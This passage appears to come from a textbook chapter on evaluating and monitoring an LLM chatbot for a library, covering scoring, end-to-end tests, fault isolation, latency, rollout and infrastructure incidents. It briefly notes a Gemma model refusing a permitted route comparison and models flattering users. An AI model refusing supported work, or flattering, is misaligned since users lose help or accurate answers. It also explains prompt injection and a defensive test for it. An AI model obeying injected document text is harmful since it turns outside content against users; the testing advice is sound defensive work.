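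A score that covers only the answered questions can therefore make a system look better than it is. Fronset's *Answer Coverage and Conditional Quality* (2026) reports a benchmark of business tasks in which Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 9.78 out of 10 for extracting facts from text but answered only 77 per cent of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.54 and answered 80 per cent. If a missing answer counts as zero, Gemini averages 7.5 and DeepSeek 7.6, which puts DeepSeek ahead.

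### Testing whole conversations

An end-to-end test submits a question through the interface a reader would use and evaluates what the reader would see. It also checks any effect outside the conversation, such as a changed loan record.

In a conversation, the system's later replies depend on its earlier ones. If the test supplies perfect earlier replies, it shows only how the system continues a conversation that has gone well. The developer should run each conversation live from the first message and grade every turn, because the system can answer the first message well and still fail on a follow-up.

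Recorded conversations make the most realistic tests. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes how Descript, an audio and video editing software company, replays real users' projects whenever it changes models. It measures quality, cost, delay and errors in under six hours. However, a recorded user can't react to a new reply. If the library's new system asks "Which branch?", the next recorded message won't contain the answer, so a colleague has to play the reader from there.

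### A small test for a transit chatbot

A small end-to-end test can be useful. *Building an eval harness for model selection and regression monitoring* (Butts, 2026) describes one for a chatbot about the performance of AC Transit, a Californian bus operator. The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini, and Butts wanted to know whether a cheaper open model could replace it without making the product worse.

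The test has 16 scenarios with 18 turns in total. Butts based them on typical questions, the limits of what the chatbot should discuss, and real failures. In one failure, a Gemma model refused to say which routes had got better or worse over four weeks, although the chatbot's tools could support the comparison.

The test runs the real product's software but replaces the live data with invented figures. In the four-week scenario, Route 1T drops the most trips, 180 in all. Dropped trips rise from 20 to 45 on Route 210 and fall from 50 to 20 on Route 6. A model can't guess such numbers, so if its reply contains them, it almost certainly used the tool results.

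A program scores each turn on five things, with no LLM judge:

| What the program checks | Weight |
|---|---|
| The right tools in the right order | 40% |
| The right arguments and dates | 25% |
| Required and forbidden words in the answer | 20% |
| The required maps, charts and tables | 10% |
| No failed or excess tool calls | 5% |

The weighted score is only for diagnosis. To pass, a turn has to be right on all five, so a turn whose only mistake is leaving a required number out of the answer scores 80 per cent and fails. Butts also reports a separate pass rate for critical behavior, such as refusing off-topic questions and remembering which route the user asked about. The comparison also lists the delay on the slowest turns and the cost per turn, including every model call it needed.

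This design suits choosing a model for one product, and the library could copy most of it. But 18 turns are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even with a perfect score, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 15 per cent, and that assumes independent turns drawn at random, while Butts picked these by hand. Each turn is worth 5.6 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

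The word check also has gaps. It requires the numbers and route names but not the relation between them, so it would accept a sentence that mixed up which route had improved. It forbids "can't" in the four-week scenario, so it would fail a good answer that used the word in a sensible caveat. Because the test uses invented data, it can't detect an outage or an out-of-date feed in the real data.

### Finding the faulty part

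When an end-to-end test fails, the developer can find the cause by replacing one part at a time with something known to be correct.

Suppose the library's system fails on 30 of 200 questions. The developer reruns those 30 with the correct rules pasted into the prompt in place of the search results, and 20 of the answers are now correct. Some of those 20 would have been correct in any rerun, so the developer also reruns the 30 questions with nothing changed. If 6 answers are correct this time, search errors account for about 14 of the failures. The developer should also rerun the other 170 questions with the correct rules pasted in, to check whether the change makes any of those answers wrong.

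The search may have found the right page in some of those 14 cases. Pasting in one correct document also removes the irrelevant passages and shortens the prompt, and either change could affect the answer. To separate these causes, the developer can add the correct document and leave the other passages in place.

If an answer is still wrong, the developer keeps the correct document in place and replaces the next part too, for example by supplying the right due date instead of the tool's result. The correct document has to stay because the original search may also be at fault, and an answer with two faults stays wrong until both are fixed. The developer then compares the model's raw reply with the text on the screen to see whether the output check or the display introduced an error.

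### Delay, cost, outages and hostile text

A correct answer that takes a minute may arrive after the reader has left. Fronset's *Budget LLM Latency on the 90th Percentile, Not the Median* covers 863,807 calls to hosted models. The median call took 5.4 seconds, but one in ten took 50 seconds or more. The question about the due date needs two model calls, so with delays like these it would have a 19 per cent chance ($1-0.9^2$) of meeting at least one slow call. Comparing medians can also lead to choosing the wrong model. In Fronset's *How Long Will This Take?* (2026), Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had a median of 18 seconds on one task and Inkling Small had a median of 27, but the slowest tenth of Nemotron's calls took at least 173 seconds, compared with 85 for Inkling's.

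Delay grows quickly as a server nears its limit. For a server that handles one question at a time, with random arrivals and handling times, the average time from question to answer is

$$T=\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda},$$

where $\mu$ is the number of questions that the server can handle per minute and $\lambda$ the number that arrive. If the library's server can handle 15 a minute, readers wait 12 seconds on average when 10 arrive and 60 seconds when 14 arrive. Real servers process requests in batches and cope better than this, but the developer should still test at the busiest expected moment, such as the hour after the library's newsletter goes out.

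The system's cost should include staff time. If a cheaper model sends ten more readers a week to the desk and each takes five minutes, the library pays for another 50 minutes of staff time a week, which may well cost more than the model saves on computing.

To test for outages, the developer switches off one part at a time. A search failure is more dangerous than a model server failure, which is obvious, because the model may still answer from what it learned in training and quote the abolished late fee in perfect staff style. The system should detect that the search returned nothing and refer the reader to the desk.

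Retrieved documents can also contain hostile text. A model receives its instructions and the documents as one sequence of tokens, so a sentence in a document can act as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. If the library's search covers event listings written by outside groups, the developer can plant a harmless instruction in a test listing, such as to end every reply with a certain word, and count how often the replies follow it. Even if none do, the test covers only the wordings tried, and an attacker would look for others. It is safer to limit the damage in advance. For example, a tool that can read only the logged-in reader's loans can't reveal anybody else's, whatever the model writes.

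### Three infrastructure faults at Anthropic

A system's quality can fall even when its weights haven't changed. The best-documented case is from August and early September 2025, when some answers from Anthropic's Claude models got worse. Anthropic explains why in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

The first fault began on 5 August, when routing software sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August misrouted more requests, and the share peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. The second fault, a wrong setting introduced on 25 August, made some servers give high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a reply in English might contain a Thai word. The third came from a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes dropped the most probable one. A workaround had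 hidden this bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests, had its engineers make spot checks, and released new versions to small groups of users first. It gives several reasons why these steps were not enough. The evaluations were too noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, which kept the scores up. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so user reports seemed to contradict one another. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

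The first fault was hard to detect in a quality score. Suppose the wrong server raised the chance of a bad answer from 10 to 30 per cent. With 0.8 per cent of requests affected, the overall rate would rise from 10 to 10.16 per cent, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise would require about 275,000 graded answers. With 16 per cent of requests affected, about 690 would be enough. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so an engineer who typed ten questions into one conversation had probably tested only one server.

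Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations, which it intends to run continuously on the servers that users reach. It also added a test for unexpected characters. Logs are better than answers for finding faults such as misrouting, because a program can compare the server that should have handled each request with the one that did.

A similar episode followed in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes it to three product changes that left the model's weights unchanged. On 4 March 2026, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. The second change, which LeadDev dates to 26 March, was a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning. The third was a line in the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. It reduced coding quality,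 and the company removed it after four days. Anthropic reports that neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the reported problems at first.

### The filter that lowered a benchmark score

In July 2026 many people concluded that Anthropic had made its model Fable 5 much worse. *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (Saxton, 2026) cites figures from a Decrypt article by Jose Antonio Lanz. The model's score on BridgeBench, a debugging test, had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 after a suspension of almost three weeks. But only three of the 12 tasks had reached Fable 5. A new safety filter had sent the other nine to a different model, and the benchmark scored each of those as zero.

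Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms the mechanism. The company had trained a new classifier to block a way around the model's safeguards. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8, and harmless coding and debugging requests are flagged more often than before. The announcement gives no benchmark scores. The reported scores are slightly inconsistent, since three perfect tasks and nine zeros would average 25.0, so the overall score may not be a simple average. Three tasks are also far too few to show that the model itself was as good as before. The same benchmark had caused a false alarm earlier. Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized* describes a supposed decline that came from comparing results on six tasks with results on 30.

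A larger test found a smaller drop. In June, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported a score of 65.5 per cent on software tasks, plus or minus 6.2. After the model returned, Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reported 54.8 per cent. If both scores have similar margins, the 10.7-point drop has a margin of about 9 points, so it is probably real. Scores fell by 19.3 points for debugging from operating data but only 2 points for building software, and they hardly changed for office work. An overcautious security filter would produce this pattern.

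Whether such a drop counts against the model itself depends on how the evaluator treats rerouted tasks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that other models helped a later version, Fable 5.1, with 195 of the 262 tasks on a test called SRE Bench. The score was 22.9 per cent with that help and 10.7 per cent when every assisted task counted as a failure. These percentages correspond to 60 and 28 solved tasks, so Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 42 per cent.

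The 42 per cent is the model's score on tasks the filter let through, which may have been easier or harder than the rest. The 22.9 per cent is the score for a customer with the fallback switched on, and the 10.7 per cent is the score for a customer who needs every answer to come from Fable 5.1. An evaluator has to say which of these a score represents, and may have to search for evidence of which model answered. In Claude Code, the switch to the other model appeared in a separate log and not in the answer, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

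Anyone who uses a hosted model or filter faces the same risk, since the provider can change it at any time. TrustList's *Gemini API reroutes 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash calls from 1 December* reports that from 1 December 2026, requests that name Gemini 2.5 Pro go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The library runs its own model, but if it uses a hosted filter or LLM judge, it should rerun its tests whenever the provider announces a change, and also on a fixed schedule to catch unannounced changes.

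### Releasing in stages

Tests before release can miss so much that engineers usually expose a new version to real use gradually. Pandey (2026), in *Your ML model passed every test*, recommends starting in shadow mode, where the new version processes live questions but nobody sees its answers. This tests the system at real load without putting readers at risk. Shadow mode can't show how readers would respond, and any tool that changes records has to stay disconnected.

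The next step is a canary release, in which a small share of users get the new version. At a large company, 1 per cent of users may send thousands of questions an hour. The library gets 300 a week, so a 5 per cent canary would include 15 questions in the first week, and a fault that affects one answer in twenty would have a 46 per cent chance of not appearing in them. The library can use a canary to catch crashes, but it needs a larger share of users to measure quality.

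A randomised comparison gives each version to half the readers. The software should assign readers rather than questions, so that nobody switches versions mid-conversation. The comparison is mainly useful for measuring what readers do afterwards, such as whether they still write to the desk about the same thing. It is an inefficient way to measure correctness, because detecting the gain from 70 to 76 per cent would take about 1,710 questions, nearly six weeks of traffic, and 57 hours of grading, compared with 34 hours for the paired test on saved questions.

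The library should write its rollback rule before the release, when nobody has a stake in keeping the new version. The rule can require going back at once after a single confirmed case of showing one reader's loans to another. For ordinary errors, suppose the old version gives a bad answer 10 per cent of the time and a colleague grades 60 random answers a week. The library could roll back in any week when 12 or more are bad. A new version that is no worse would trigger a rollback in 1.5 per cent of weeks. If the failure rate had doubled to 20 per cent, there would be an 80 per cent chance of triggering one within two weeks.

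Over a full year, though, the same rule has a 53 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, so after the first month an alarm should lead someone to investigate instead of forcing a rollback.

A rollback has to restore the adapter, system prompt, template, filter and search index together, or the library will be running a combination that nobody has tested. It also needs rehearsal, because Pandey has seen teams discover during an incident that their "instant rollback" took 40 minutes and required three approvals.

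### Watching the live system

After release, a program can ask the chat page 50 fixed questions every night and check the answers against the current rules. It can also track delays, refusals, failed searches and the share of readers sent to the desk. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to read traces. However, the nightly questions would miss a fault that affects few requests, as the one at Anthropic did at first.

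User ratings are cheaper but miss the errors that matter most, which are the ones readers don't notice. Suppose 30 of the library's 300 weekly answers are wrong, and 20 of the readers who get them don't notice. If 2 per cent of satisfied readers press thumbs up and 20 per cent of those who spot an error press thumbs down, the library gets about six positive ratings and two negative ones. Now suppose the wrong answers become more convincing and only five readers notice. Negative ratings fall from two to one, even though five more people are misled. Quick ratings can also reward flattery, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

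Written complaints are more useful than scores. Anthropic says users' descriptions and examples helped it isolate its three faults, even though the first reports had looked like ordinary variation. *Turning Fails into Features* (Wilinski and Balocco, 2025) describes how the automation company Zapier turns such feedback into repeatable tests. The library should save the trace with each complaint, because the rules or the search index may have changed by the time somebody investigates.

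Real questions also become less like those in the test set over time. Students ask about study rooms before exams, a new branch opens, and readers who get good answers about opening hours start asking about disputed fines. In the earlier example of routine and unusual questions, if the unusual ones grow from a fifth of the total to two-fifths, the overall failure rate rises from 6.8 to 12.6 per cent without any change to the system, while the score on the old test set stays the same.

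The test set itself can also become unreliable. If a reference answer quotes last year's fee, a correct reply will fail. Each time the developer fixes a failure found with the test set, the remaining questions become a little easier than the ones readers ask.

The library therefore needs two sets. One stays fixed, apart from corrections when the rules change, so that the developer can compare this year's adapter with last year's on the same questions. The other is a fresh random sample of live questions each month, which a colleague grades and sorts by type. If a type of question becomes more common or its failure rate rises, the developer adds examples of it to the next version of the fixed set and runs the old adapter on them too.
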